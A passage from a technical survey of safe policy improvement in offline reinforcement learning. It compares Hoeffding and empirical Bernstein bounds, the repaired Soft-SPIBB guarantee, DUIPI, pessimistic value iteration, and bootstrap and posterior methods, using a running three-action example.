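Returns from the same run are rarely independent. If the run visits the pair at time t and again h steps later, the first return contains the second, multiplied by γ^h. Scholl (2021), in *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposes using at most one return per episode. If the process never ends, he keeps only visits far enough apart that γ^h is negligible. With γ = 0.95, γ^h falls below 0.01 after 90 steps, so a run of 10,000 steps gives at most about 110 usable returns for any pair. N in the formula must be the number of returns kept, which can be far below the visit count.

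### Using the spread of the returns

Hoeffding's inequality holds even for returns that take only the lowest and highest values in their range, but most returns vary much less. For example, if each step independently gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and γ = 0.95, the return can lie anywhere between 0 and 20. Its standard deviation is only 1.6, because high and low rewards largely cancel over many steps.

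Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound that takes advantage of this. For N independent quantities between 0 and 1 with sample variance V, the true mean exceeds the following lower bound with probability at least 1−δ:

observed mean − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / N ) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(N−1))

The proof starts from Bennett's inequality, which has the same form as the bound but uses the true variance. Because the true variance is unknown, the proof also shows that the true standard deviation exceeds the observed one by at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/(N−1)). Each of these two inequalities is then given a failure probability of δ/2. The factor of 7/3 in the bound's last term is the sum of 1/3 from Bennett's inequality and 2 from the correction for the unknown variance.

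The three-action example is unfavorable to this bound, which gave a lower value than Hoeffding's inequality for every action in the earlier table. For A and B, it would still give lower values with more data, because at the table's failure probability Hoeffding's margin stays narrower for any success rate between about 0.32 and 0.68. For C, the sample variance is zero, so the first term is also zero, but the second term is 4.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

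The return from 0 to 20 described above has a standard deviation of 0.08 when rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. Here the two margins are about equal at 100 records, and at 10,000 the empirical Bernstein margin is a quarter as wide as Hoeffding's. The empirical Bernstein bound therefore suits long processes with plenty of data and returns that vary little.

*Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) shows that splitting δ in half is wasteful. In large samples, the split makes the interval 11 per cent longer than necessary at δ = 0.05. The excess is smaller when a union bound has already divided δ among many pairs, falling to 4 per cent at δ = 0.00025.

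### Why Soft-SPIBB's guarantee failed

The choice between bounding probabilities and bounding values decided whether Soft-SPIBB, the method with an error budget ε in each state, had a valid safety proof. The more general of Nadjahi and colleagues' two theorems uses e_P, the error bound for transition probabilities, and must therefore control how errors spread. The model's value for a pair contains the pair's own error and, discounted by γ, the errors of the pairs that follow. The theorem assumes that the expected error grows by at most a factor κ per step:

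Σ P(s′|s,a) π_b(a′|s′) e_P(s′,a′) ≤ κ e_P(s,a), with κ < 1/γ

The sum runs over all next pairs (s′,a′). Under this assumption, the contributions of all later steps add up to at most

e_P(s,a) × (1 + κγ + (κγ)² + …) = e_P(s,a) / (1−κγ)

The series has a finite sum only if κγ is below 1.

Scholl and colleagues' counterexample, the state with n equally likely end states, violates this assumption for every dataset once n is large enough. The average error at the end states is √n times the error at the first state if the records are divided equally among them, and larger if they aren't. This is because 1/√N is convex, so moving a record from a state with few records to one with many raises the first state's error more than it lowers the second's. With 100 records and four end states, 1/√N is 0.1 at the first state. At the end states it averages 0.2 if each has 25 records, and 0.267 if one has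 70 and the others have ten each. At γ = 0.95, the assumption requires this average to be below 0.106.

Ordinary datasets break the assumption in a simpler way. The error e_P is infinite at any pair without records, so the assumption fails if even one such pair can follow a recorded one. Scholl tried capping the error at 2, the largest possible L1 distance. On randomly generated processes with about 200 pairs and γ = 0.95, at least 30 pairs still violated the assumption, even with 10,000 trajectories. Lowering γ to 0.7 left at least ten violations. Soft-SPIBB may still behave safely on such processes, but this theorem doesn't prove that it does.

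### The repaired guarantee

Nadjahi and colleagues' other theorem compares the two policies through the baseline's action values alone, and Scholl and colleagues corrected it. Its starting point is an exact identity for the difference in value between the new policy π and the baseline:

V_π(s) − V_b(s) = Σₛ′ d(s′) Σₐ Q(s′,a) [π(a|s′) − π_b(a|s′)]

Here d(s′) is the expected discounted number of visits that the new policy makes to s′ when it starts in s, and Q is the baseline's true action value. The inner sum is the gain from following π for one step in s′ and the baseline from then on.

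The proof splits Q into the average return Q̂ and its error. Because the budget limits the error-weighted change of the policy, the error part can cost at most εG_max per visit. The part with Q̂ can't be negative if the new policy is "advantageous", which means that in every state

Σₐ Q̂(s,a) π(a|s) ≥ Σₐ Q̂(s,a) π_b(a|s)

The discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ). With probability at least 1−δ, the new policy therefore satisfies, in every state,

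V_π(s) ≥ V_b(s) − εG_max/(1−γ)

This argument doesn't require κ because all the errors are in the baseline's own action values. Hoeffding's inequality bounds these errors separately for each state-action pair, so the proof doesn't have to account for how they propagate between pairs. It does assume that the returns averaged for each pair are independent.

Soft-SPIBB itself doesn't qualify, because after the first round it maximises the values of its own latest policy instead of the baseline's. Even in the first round, it takes the baseline's values from the estimated model instead of from average returns. Scholl and colleagues' repaired algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, keeps a second tally in each state to ensure that the policy remains advantageous.

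In the three-action example, returns lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting ½ from every return leaves the problem unchanged and makes G_max = ½. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05, the user sets ε = 0.1. With δ = 0.05, e_Q is 0.146 for A, 0.456 for B and 1.547 for C. These errors are still proportional to 1/√N, so C again has the highest estimated gain per unit of error. The learner moves 0.059 of the probability from A to C and loses 0.006. This loss is within the guarantee, which limits how much the learner can lose on C but doesn't stop it from choosing C. With the error function based on Maurer and Pontil's bound, the learner also shifts probability to C, but only 0.011.

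The guarantee needs less data than SPIBB's, but still a lot. Consider a process with 50 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. If the user tolerates a loss of 0.1, ε has to be 0.01. A policy may then move all its probability from one action to another only if the two actions' errors add up to at most 0.01, which takes about 720,000 independent returns for each action at δ = 0.05. SPIBB's original threshold for the same loss is 14 million records per state-action pair. In the published experiments on such processes, Nadjahi and colleagues used ε = 2 and, as far as Scholl could tell from their code, δ = 1. With ε = 2, the permitted loss is 20, although no policy there can lose more than 1, and δ = 1 allows the bound to fail every time.

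Scholl tightens the bound slightly by adding the estimated gain in the starting state to the right-hand side, which is valid because the process visits that state at least once. The gain in later states would also count, but the number of visits to them depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

### Passing variances through the Bellman equation

Another approach is to calculate how uncertainty in the model's probabilities and rewards affects each action value. Unlike averaging returns, this uses the model's information about later states. Daniel Schneegass, Alexander Hans and Steffen Udluft proposed such a method in 2010, called DUIPI (diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration).

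It relies on the standard rule for the propagation of errors. If a result f depends on several uncorrelated inputs Xᵢ, its variance is approximately the sum of (∂f/∂Xᵢ)² Var(Xᵢ). Here the result is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation in the estimated model:

Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) [ R̂(s,a,s′) + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) ]

R̂(s,a,s′) is the average reward on the transitions that ended in s′. The derivative with respect to Q(s′,a′) is γP̂(s′|s,a)π(a′|s′). With respect to P̂(s′|s,a) it is R̂(s,a,s′) + γV(s′), and with respect to R̂(s,a,s′) it is P̂(s′|s,a). Squaring each derivative gives

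Var Q(s,a) ≈ γ² Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a)² Σₐ′ π(a′|s′)² Var Q(s′,a′)
 + Σₛ′ [R̂(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]² Var P̂(s′|s,a)
 + Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a)² Var R̂(s,a,s′)

(The version printed by Scholl and colleagues lacks the squares on the derivatives in the last two lines.) The first line carries the uncertainty of later pairs backward, and the other two add the uncertainty from the pair's own records. The learner repeats this calculation alongside ordinary policy evaluation. It then improves the policy using

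Q(s,a) − ξ √Var Q(s,a)

where ξ sets the degree of caution. If the uncertainty about Q follows a normal distribution, the true value exceeds this number with probability F(ξ), where F is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 95 per cent for ξ = 1.645 and 99 per cent for ξ = 2.33. Each statement concerns one pair. To cover 100 pairs at once with probability 95 per cent, the union bound would require ξ = 3.29.

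"Diagonal" means that the method ignores correlations between the inputs, which can make the estimated uncertainty too high or too low. Suppose an action has 100 records and leads with equal probability to two states that are both worth 10. The next state is worth 10 either way, so errors in the estimated probabilities don't matter. But the formula allows both probabilities to be too high at once, and it gives a standard deviation of 0.71 (ignoring discounting). If both states were worth 0, it would give 0, so the estimate depends on where the reward scale has its zero. The formula can also understate the uncertainty. If an action leads to 25 equally likely states that all lead to the same uncertain pair, an error in that pair's value affects all 25 states' values. The formula treats these 25 errors as independent, so it understates the resulting standard deviation by a factor of five.

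Schneegass and colleagues also derived a version with the full covariance matrix, which is much slower. According to Scholl and colleagues, the correlations mattered in a test with six states and two actions but not in one with 18 states and four actions. Two tests are weak evidence for ignoring the correlations in all larger problems.

The normality assumption is least accurate for actions with the fewest records. In the three-action example, a uniform prior over success rates gives C a mean of 0.833 and a standard deviation of 0.141. At ξ = 1.645, C scores 0.602 and A scores 0.562, so DUIPI chooses C, the bad action. The exact distribution for C is skewed, and there is a 95 per cent probability that its true rate exceeds 0.549. Using this exact bound, with the same level of caution, would have put C below A and avoided the error.

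A prior also gives state-action pairs with no records a finite uncertainty and a plausible value. Scholl and colleagues found that DUIPI sometimes chose such pairs, so they set the probability of unrecorded actions to zero in states where an alternative existed. This considerably improved DUIPI's performance.

Later work changed the recursion so that it no longer needs the correlations between later values. For any weighted average, the variance is at most the weighted average of the individual variances, however strongly the individual terms are correlated. Replacing the squared weights in the first line of the formula with the weights themselves gives

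U(s,a) = u(s,a) + γ² Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) U(s′,a′)

where u(s,a) is the variance that comes from the pair's own records. Brendan O'Donoghue and colleagues called a recursion of this form the uncertainty Bellman equation in 2018 and used it for exploration. It gives the right answer for the 25 states with a shared error. If their errors were independent, it would overstate the variance 25-fold. It also assumes that the errors at a pair are independent of those at the pairs that follow, which fails when a process returns to the same pair.

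### Value iteration with lower confidence bounds

A variance estimate needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution before it becomes a guarantee. Pessimistic value iteration builds a proven confidence bound into the Bellman equation instead. Ordinary value iteration repeats one update, which sets each action's value to its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and each state's value to that of its best action. The pessimistic version subtracts a penalty b each time:

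Q(s,a) ← R̂(s,a) − b(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) ← maxₐ Q(s,a)

*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the idea to Jin and colleagues, who wrote *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, and then to VI-LCB, the version by Rashidinejad and colleagues. RaMDP has the same form, but its users choose the size of the penalty by trial. VI-LCB derives it from Hoeffding's inequality:

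b(s,a) = V_max √( L / N(s,a) )

L contains the logarithm of the number of pairs and rounds, divided by δ. With probability 1−δ, the computed values then never exceed the true values of the policy the algorithm returns.

The learner's value function depends on the same records as the penalty, and covering all possible value functions with a union bound would bring back a factor of √|S| in the error. Rashidinejad and colleagues avoid this by splitting the dataset at random into about ln(size)/(1−γ) shares and using a fresh share in each round. The values from earlier rounds are then independent of the new records, but each round has far fewer records to use. At γ = 0.95, a dataset of 10,000 records gives 185 shares of 54 records each. They note that the split is there for the proof and is unnecessary in practice.

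The learned policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most twice the expected discounted sum of the penalties along the comparison policy's path, plus a term that disappears as the rounds continue. If the comparison policy is the baseline, this bound guarantees safe policy improvement, and the learner doesn't have to know the baseline's probabilities. In the three-action example, the Hoeffding margins are 0.073, 0.228 and 0.774. Weighted by the baseline's probabilities and doubled, they add up to 0.188, the largest loss possible under the bound. C contributes little despite its large margin because the baseline rarely plays it. The actual loss is 0.0035, because the learner chooses A.

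*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) replaces the graded penalty with a threshold. Its algorithms estimate the share of the data that falls on each pair and, in every update, assign the worst possible value, 0, to pairs whose share is below the threshold. This resembles R-MIN but extends to large state spaces, where a density estimate replaces the count. The learned policy performs at least nearly as well as any policy that seldom leaves the well-covered pairs. In the experiments, the threshold was 10 divided by the number of records, equivalent to ten visits.

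Liu and colleagues criticize methods that check only whether an action is common in its state. An action can have a high probability in a state that appears only once in the dataset, which makes its estimated value unreliable. They also show a case where SPIBB fails because it has to estimate the baseline from the data. In their small test processes, the competing methods at first did worse as the dataset grew, because rare and misleading transitions began to appear. Those methods recovered only when the dataset contained many records of the rare state-action pairs.

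### How many records pessimism needs

Most of the theory measures the learned policy against the best possible policy instead of the baseline. The data must then cover what the best policy does. Let d*(s,a) be the discounted share of time that the best policy spends at a pair, and μ(s,a) the pair's expected share of the dataset. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

C* = max over (s,a) of d*(s,a) / μ(s,a)

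The coefficient C* equals 1 if the best policy collected the data. In the three-action example, the best policy always plays B, which the baseline plays 9 per cent of the time, so C* is about 11. Actions that the best policy avoids don't affect C*, however rare they are in the data. Earlier theorems required the data to cover every policy.

Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learned policy should come within α of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Rashidinejad and colleagues' version needs

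|S| C* / ((1−γ)⁵ α²)

records. They also proved a lower bound with a smaller power of 1/(1−γ) and suspected that a Bernstein penalty would close the gap. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it does. The main term of their penalty is

√( c ln(n/((1−γ)δ)) × Var(V) / N(s,a) )

where n is the size of the whole dataset, c is a constant, and Var(V) is the variance of the next state's value under the estimated probabilities. A second term, proportional to 1/N(s,a), takes over when records are few or the observed variance is very small. An action whose next states are all worth nearly the same now receives a much smaller penalty than one with the same visit count that leads to either a very good state or a very bad one. With this penalty, the requirement falls to

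|S| C* / ((1−γ)³ α²)

and no algorithm can improve on this growth by more than logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.95, the saving is a factor of 400.

Half of the improvement, a factor of 1/(1−γ), or 20, comes from the variance. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the next state's value, which is 20, so the variance could be as high as 100 at every step. Over an effective horizon of 20 steps, this adds up to 2,000. But the return also lies between 0 and 20, so its variance can't exceed 100, and that variance is the discounted sum of the variances at the individual steps. The variance therefore can't be large at every step, and the Bernstein penalty takes this into account.

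The other factor of 20 comes from using all the records in every round. Li and colleagues replace the split with a "leave-one-out" argument. For each state, they construct an auxiliary process that doesn't use that state's records. Its values are independent of those records but close enough to the real values for the bound to carry over to them.

They also refine the coverage coefficient by replacing d*(s,a) with 1/|S| wherever d*(s,a) is larger. In a process with 25 states, if the best policy spends 80 per cent of its time in one state-action pair, the refined coefficient counts only 4 per cent, because a moderate share of the data is enough to estimate that pair well. The refined coefficient is never larger than C* and can be below 1.

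Pessimistic versions of Q-learning, which don't estimate a model of the environment, can achieve the same growth if they add a variance-reduction technique. Their guarantee becomes optimal only for datasets larger than about |S|C*/(1−γ)⁵. With 25 states, C* = 2 and γ = 0.95, that is 160 million records. Li and colleagues' result for VI-LCB has no such minimum dataset size.

The theorem for discounted processes assumes that every record is an independent draw, but real datasets consist of runs in which each state follows from the last. For processes with a fixed number of steps H, Li and colleagues handle whole runs by dividing the dataset into two halves. One half determines how many records of each state the learner may use, and the learner draws that many at random from the other half. The learner then needs H⁴|S|C*/α² records, which is again optimal up to logarithmic factors. *Statistical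 and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and Chen and colleagues (2026) still present the Bernstein version of VI-LCB as the method that attains the minimal sample size up to logarithmic factors.

The constants in Li and colleagues' proof are too large for practical use. With 25 states, C* = 2, γ = 0.95 and α = 0.4 (2 per cent of the highest possible value), their lower bound shows that about 100 records are too few, but their proof guarantees success only with more than 300 trillion. With c = 144, which they give as sufficient, the penalty reduces a pair's value to zero until the pair has about 4,400 records in a dataset of 10,000. At most two pairs can have that many, so a user has to choose a far smaller constant, which the proof doesn't cover.

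## Resampling the data and sampling from a posterior

Confidence bounds are wide because they have to hold for every environment that could have produced the data. A computer can instead simulate how much an estimate varies, either by resampling the dataset or by drawing many models that fit it. The resulting intervals are usually much narrower, but their guarantees hold only for large datasets or under an assumed prior, and neither condition is safe to rely on for an action with only four records.

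### Bootstrapping a value estimate

The direct way to find out how far an estimate can be trusted would be to collect the whole dataset again a thousand times. The statistical bootstrap uses the existing dataset as a substitute for the environment:

1. Estimate the policy's value from the original data and call the result v̂.
2. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all.
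3. Refit the model to the new dataset and evaluate the same policy in it, which gives v*.
4. Write down the error v* − v̂.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and sort the errors.

The 95 per cent interval runs from v̂ − q₀.₉₇₅ to v̂ − q₀.₀₂₅, where q₀.₀₂₅ and q₀.₉₇₅ are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the errors. The higher percentile sets the lower end because, if resampling often raises the estimate by some amount, chance may have raised the original estimate by the same amount.

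In the three-action example, A succeeded in 270 of 450 tries, a rate of 0.6. About one resample in 20 contains 287 or more successes, a rate about 0.038 or more above the observed one. Subtracting 0.038 from 0.6 gives a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound of 0.562 for A. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.542 at the same level.

*Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* shortens the bootstrap calculation, which otherwise refits the model to a full-sized dataset each time. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021) first pick a small random subset of the runs, then fill the resample with copies of runs from that subset. If there are 10,000 runs and the subset size is the square root of that number, each refit handles only 100 distinct runs.

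The bootstrap does not guarantee the stated coverage for a dataset of a given size. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), which combined the bootstrap with learned models to get lower bounds from less data, acknowledges this but says the bootstrap has worked well in practice, including for high-risk medical predictions.

### Episodes or single transitions

A dataset usually consists of episodes, meaning runs from a starting state to an end. Step 2 can draw whole episodes or single transitions, and researchers have disagreed about which is right.

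Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, resampled transitions to build a confidence interval for a policy's value. They proved that the interval's coverage approaches the nominal level as the number of transitions n grows, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. The proof assumes that the transitions are independent and that every state-action pair the evaluated policy visits has at least a fixed share of the data distribution. They show that a weaker condition, common in earlier work, is not enough for their proof. That condition only limits the ratio between how often the policy visits a pair and how often the pair appears in the data. When a pair's share rises from zero to a tiny amount, its estimate jumps from an arbitrary default to whatever the first record showed, but the bootstrap theory assumes that estimates change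 smoothly.

Hao and colleagues object to resampling individual transitions because transitions from the same episode depend on each other. They compared resampling transitions and resampling whole episodes with the true distribution of errors on a small grid with a cliff. Resampling episodes reproduced the distribution closely, while resampling transitions gave an irregular and incorrect one. They also proved that resampling episodes recovers the right error distribution in the limit for value functions that are linear in known features, which include value functions stored as tables.

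The theorem and the counterexample are compatible, since the theorem assumes independent transitions and the counterexample used dependent ones. The counterexample may also have a simpler cause than dependence. Any given record is missing from about 37 per cent of resamples. Resampling whole episodes removes all of an episode's records together, but resampling single transitions can remove every record that leaves a state while keeping others that lead into it. The refitted model then has to use a default for that state. This would matter most in small datasets, where many states have only one or two records.

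On Frozen Lake, a small grid task, Kostrikov and Nachum's intervals missed the true value far too often with fewer than 50 episodes. Hao and colleagues saw the same problem with ten episodes and recommend the bootstrap only above 50 episodes. Their intervals were otherwise close to the ideal width and much narrower than those from concentration inequalities. However, these recommendations concern the value of one policy, estimated from a whole dataset, and even a dataset of 50,000 episodes can contain a state-action pair with only four records.

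### New trajectories from the estimated model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, resample neither episodes nor transitions. They fit the estimated model and let it generate new episodes:

1. Estimate separate transition probabilities for each step of the episode, and keep the rewards observed on each transition.
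2. Start a new episode from the known distribution of starting states.
3. At each step, draw an action from the baseline, a next state from the estimated probabilities and a reward from those observed on that transition.
4. Generate as many episodes as the original dataset had, re-estimate the model from them and compute the new policy's value in it.
5. Subtract the original estimate, and repeat from step 2.

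If the baseline's action probabilities are unknown, the method can use the observed frequencies of its actions instead. It can also use fragments of episodes. For example, one record of a transition from a first state to a second, and another from the second to a third, are enough to generate a path through all three.

To evaluate the baseline itself, the method can simply average the generated returns. Wang and colleagues prove that the spread of this average approaches the spread of the ordinary average return. For a different policy, they assume that the baseline has a positive chance of reaching every pair the policy uses, at the step where it uses it. The generated errors then approach a normal distribution with the same variance as the real ones. Multiplied by the number of episodes, this variance is

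σ² = Σₕ E_b[ (d_π,ₕ(s,a) / d_b,ₕ(s,a))² × Var(r + V(s′) | s,a) ]

Here h is the step, d_π,ₕ and d_b,ₕ are the chances that the new policy and the baseline visit the pair at that step, and E_b is the average over the baseline's data. For a policy that always plays C, the ratio is 100 and the variance of an outcome is 0.25, so σ² is 0.01 × 100² × 0.25 = 25. With 500 records, the standard error is √(25/500) = 0.22, which is about right for an action with four or five records. But the calculation uses C's true variance, and four successes in four tries would give an estimated variance of zero.

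Wang and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. The "time-varying" process has two states, two actions and ten steps. One state is a trap, and the chance of falling into it changes from step to step. The baseline picks both actions equally often. In the state that isn't a trap, the new policy picks one action three times as often as the other. Cliff-walking is a grid where a fall gives a reward of −50 and any other move gives −1. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a random neighbour, possibly the intended one. The new policy is nearly optimal, and the baseline is a noisier version of it. The table shows how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value, then their average width. "Same policy" means that the evaluated policy also collected the data.

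| Test | Episodes | Resampled episodes | Resampled transitions | Generated episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying, new policy | 50 | 0.91 / 2.98 | 0.93 / 3.29 | 0.89 / 2.13 |
| Time-varying, new policy | 100 | 0.92 / 1.53 | 0.93 / 1.77 | 0.93 / 1.36 |
| Time-varying, new policy | 1,000 | 0.95 / 0.39 | 0.94 / 0.39 | 0.95 / 0.39 |
| Cliff, same policy | 10 | 0.88 / 20.1 | 1.00 / 117.3 | 0.89 / 20.9 |
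| Cliff, same policy | 50 | 0.95 / 10.0 | 0.97 / 26.7 | 0.94 / 10.0 |
| Cliff, new policy | 50 | 0.93 / 944 | 0.99 / 2,370 | 0.72 / 687 |
| Cliff, new policy | 100 | 0.99 / 66.5 | 1.00 / 263.9 | 0.86 / 95.9 |
| Cliff, new policy | 200 | 0.94 / 5.56 | 0.90 / 5.54 | 0.88 / 5.57 |
| Cliff, new policy | 500 | 0.93 / 3.52 | 0.95 / 3.49 | 0.95 / 3.50 |

Each entry comes from only 100 simulated datasets, so differences of two or three percentage points mean little. Resampling transitions works badly on the cliff with few episodes, as Hao and colleagues found. By 500 episodes all three methods agree, so the dispute matters mainly for small datasets.

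Generating episodes gave the narrowest intervals in the time-varying process. On the cliff, the method failed when the policy was new and there was little data, which is when safe policy improvement needs it most. Its 95 per cent interval from 50 episodes missed the true value in 28 of 100 datasets. Wang and colleagues say the method gives much shorter intervals in this setting, but at 100 episodes its 95 per cent intervals were wider on average than those from resampled episodes and still contained the true value less often.

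With 50 episodes on the cliff and a new policy, resampling episodes misjudged the variance by 553 in the median dataset, and by between 552 and 554 in half of all datasets. Errors this similar suggest that the true variance is about 555 and that most datasets gave estimates close to zero. The variance apparently comes from a few datasets that produce wildly wrong estimates because of rare transitions, and it cannot be detected by resampling a dataset that lacks those transitions, however many times one does so.

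### Four successes in four tries

C is the simplest example of this problem. All four of its records are successes, so every resample that contains C gives it a rate of 1.0. (About 2 per cent of resamples of the 500 records contain no C and leave its rate undefined.) The spread is zero, so the lower bound for C is 1.000, compared with 0.562 for A and 0.543 for B. The method picks C, as the naive learner did.

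Neither a stricter confidence level nor a union bound helps, because an interval of zero width stays at zero width for every δ. An action with a true success rate of 0.50 succeeds four times out of four in one dataset in 16, and among ten such actions at least one does so in 48 per cent of datasets. A learner that maximises bootstrapped lower bounds will tend to choose such an action. With several states, a state-action pair recorded only once leads to the same next state in every resample, so the bootstrap gives that transition no uncertainty and measures only the uncertainty in what follows.

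The same failure occurs in exploration. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2018) considers a learner that repeatedly resamples its past rewards and plays the action with the highest resampled average. If the best action fails on its first try, its resampled average stays at 0 and the learner may never try it again. The expected loss then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Trying every action k times at the start makes this failure rarer but doesn't remove it. *GuideBoot* (2021) gives the example of an advertisement that was shown a few times and got no clicks, so its estimated click rate has a mean and variance of zero. A run of failures is the dangerous case for an exploring learner, while a batch learner is in danger from a run of successes, because nothing corrects the mistake afterwards.

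The usual remedy is to add invented records. *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration* (2015) found artificial data crucial in a test of this kind, while the type of bootstrap made little difference. Kveton and colleagues add a fixed number of successes and failures for every real record. If they add one success and one failure, a true rate p becomes (p + 1)/3, which keeps the actions in order but shrinks the gaps between their rates to a third. *Multiplier Bootstrap-based Exploration* (2023) replaces resampling with random weights on the records. It finds that weighting alone also fails, so it adds invented rewards at both ends of the possible range.

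Vaswani, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *New Insights into Bootstrapping for Bandits*, show that ordinary resampling produces extreme outcomes too rarely, even after adding one invented success and one invented failure per action. After 20 successes in 20 tries, resampling with these two additions gives a success rate below 0.75 in about 0.035 per cent of cases, compared with 0.24 per cent for a Bayesian calculation that starts from a uniform prior. If each record's weight is instead drawn from an exponential distribution, the weighted success rate follows the Bayesian distribution exactly.

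Kostrikov and Nachum also propose mixing each estimate with a default value, which restores the smoothness their proof needs but centres the interval on a biased value. Another of their proposals adds two copies of every record, one with a higher reward and one with a lower. They recommend shifting the reward by a quarter of the standard deviation of the dataset's rewards, and on Frozen Lake this raised coverage to slightly above the nominal level. In the three-action example the shift is 0.12, far too little to offset C's lucky run.

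The table gives one-sided 95 per cent lower bounds for A and C under several of these remedies. B ranks below A in every row.

| Treatment of the records | A | C | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | 0.56 | 1.00 | C |
| Shifted rewards, recommended size | 0.56 | 0.91 | C |
| One success and one failure added per action, errors subtracted | 0.56 | 0.67 | C |
| The same, using the 5th percentile of the resampled rates directly | 0.56 | 0.50 | A |
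| One success and one failure added per record | 0.51 | 0.42 | A |
| Exponential weights, one success and one failure added per action | 0.56 | 0.55 | A |

The third and fourth rows use the same resamples and differ only in how the percentile is taken from them. Subtracting the high errors works poorly for C because C's rate can't exceed 1, which limits how large those errors can be. The fifth row's numbers are on the shrunken scale, so they can't be compared directly with the baseline's 0.6035.

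The noise could also be made larger. Kostrikov and Nachum give a size that always suffices, which here is 1.22, ten times the size they recommend. C's lower bound then drops below 0.2 and A's to about 0.51, but intervals that wide lose much of the bootstrap's advantage. A count threshold would sacrifice less of it. With ten records, an action with a true rate of 0.50 shows only successes in just one dataset in 1,000.

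### Posterior distributions and their quantiles

The invented records play the part of a prior. For an action that succeeds or fails, a beta distribution can describe what one believes about its success rate. A prior with parameters α and β counts as α earlier successes and β earlier failures, and every real record adds 1 to one of them. (The same distribution supplied Wienhöft and colleagues' formula for the count threshold.) For transitions to several next states, the Dirichlet distribution does the same:

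P(·|s,a) ~ Dirichlet(α₁ + N(s,a,s₁), …, α_k + N(s,a,s_k))

To estimate the uncertainty in Q(s,a), the learner draws a complete set of transition probabilities from the posterior, solves the Bellman equation for the given policy in that model and records Q(s,a). It repeats this many times, sorts the values and takes a low quantile, for instance the 5 per cent quantile. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) applies this method to the value of the starting state, drawing 147 models and using the 15th lowest value as the 10 per cent quantile.

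Sampling whole models accounts for the correlations that DUIPI leaves out. The probabilities in each draw add up to 1, so two next states of equal value create no spurious uncertainty. Sampling also does not require assuming that values are normally distributed.

With a uniform prior, α = β = 1, the 5 per cent quantiles in the three-action example are about 0.56 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.55 for C. The learner again plays A, but only narrowly prefers it to C. If it used the 6 per cent quantile instead, the values would be 0.564 for A and 0.570 for C, and it would play C. Under the same posterior, the probability that C is better than A is 92 per cent.

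With only four records of C, the prior decides the result:

| Invented records per action | C's average after updating | 5% quantile, A | 5% quantile, B | 5% quantile, C | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ success, ½ failure | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.64 | C |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | A |
| 2 successes, 2 failures | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 | A |
| 6 successes, 4 failures | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | A |

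The first row uses the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians adopt as a neutral default about as readily as the uniform prior, and it leads to choosing C. The prior in the last row assumes that a new action is probably about as good as the familiar ones, an assumption that an owner who knows the plant might be able to defend. Compared with the first row, it changes the figure for A by less than 0.002 and the figure for C by 0.13.

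In larger processes, a uniform prior can outweigh the data. With 25 possible next states, it adds 25 invented records to each state-action pair. If an action has led to the same state ten times out of ten, the posterior mean for that transition is 11/35, or 0.31. Giving each state 1/25 of a record instead raises it to 0.91.

### Model sets built from a posterior

A quantile for each pair under a fixed policy isn't enough to identify the best policy. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes a common approach, which draws N models and looks for the policy with the highest k-th worst performance among them. With k = 1, this is robust planning. The level of caution can only be set in multiples of 1/N, and the objective ignores every model except the k-th worst.

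*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) keeps robust planning but uses the posterior to shrink the set of models. Its simpler method, BCI, centres the set on the posterior mean transition probabilities. For each state-action pair, it samples many transition distributions from the posterior, measures their L1 distances from the centre and picks the smallest radius that contains all but a fraction δ/(|S||A|) of the samples. This simulated radius replaces the one from Weissman's formula. The set still covers every value function and every policy at once, which robust planning doesn't need.

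Their other method, RSVF, covers only the value functions that matter. For a given value function v, the learner computes the average value of the next state under each posterior draw and finds the quantile g that all but a fraction δ/(|S||A|) of the draws exceed. The model set is large enough for v if it contains at least one set of probabilities under which this average is at most g. Suppose ten records lead three times to a first state, twice to a second and five times to a third, where the third state has value 1 and the others have value 0. At δ = 0.1 with three state-action pairs, the worst model within Weissman's bound gives the third state zero probability, so the guaranteed average is 0. The posterior quantile from a uniform prior is 0.22.

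The best value function depends on the model set, and the set depends on the value function. RSVF therefore proceeds in rounds:

1. Start with one value function.
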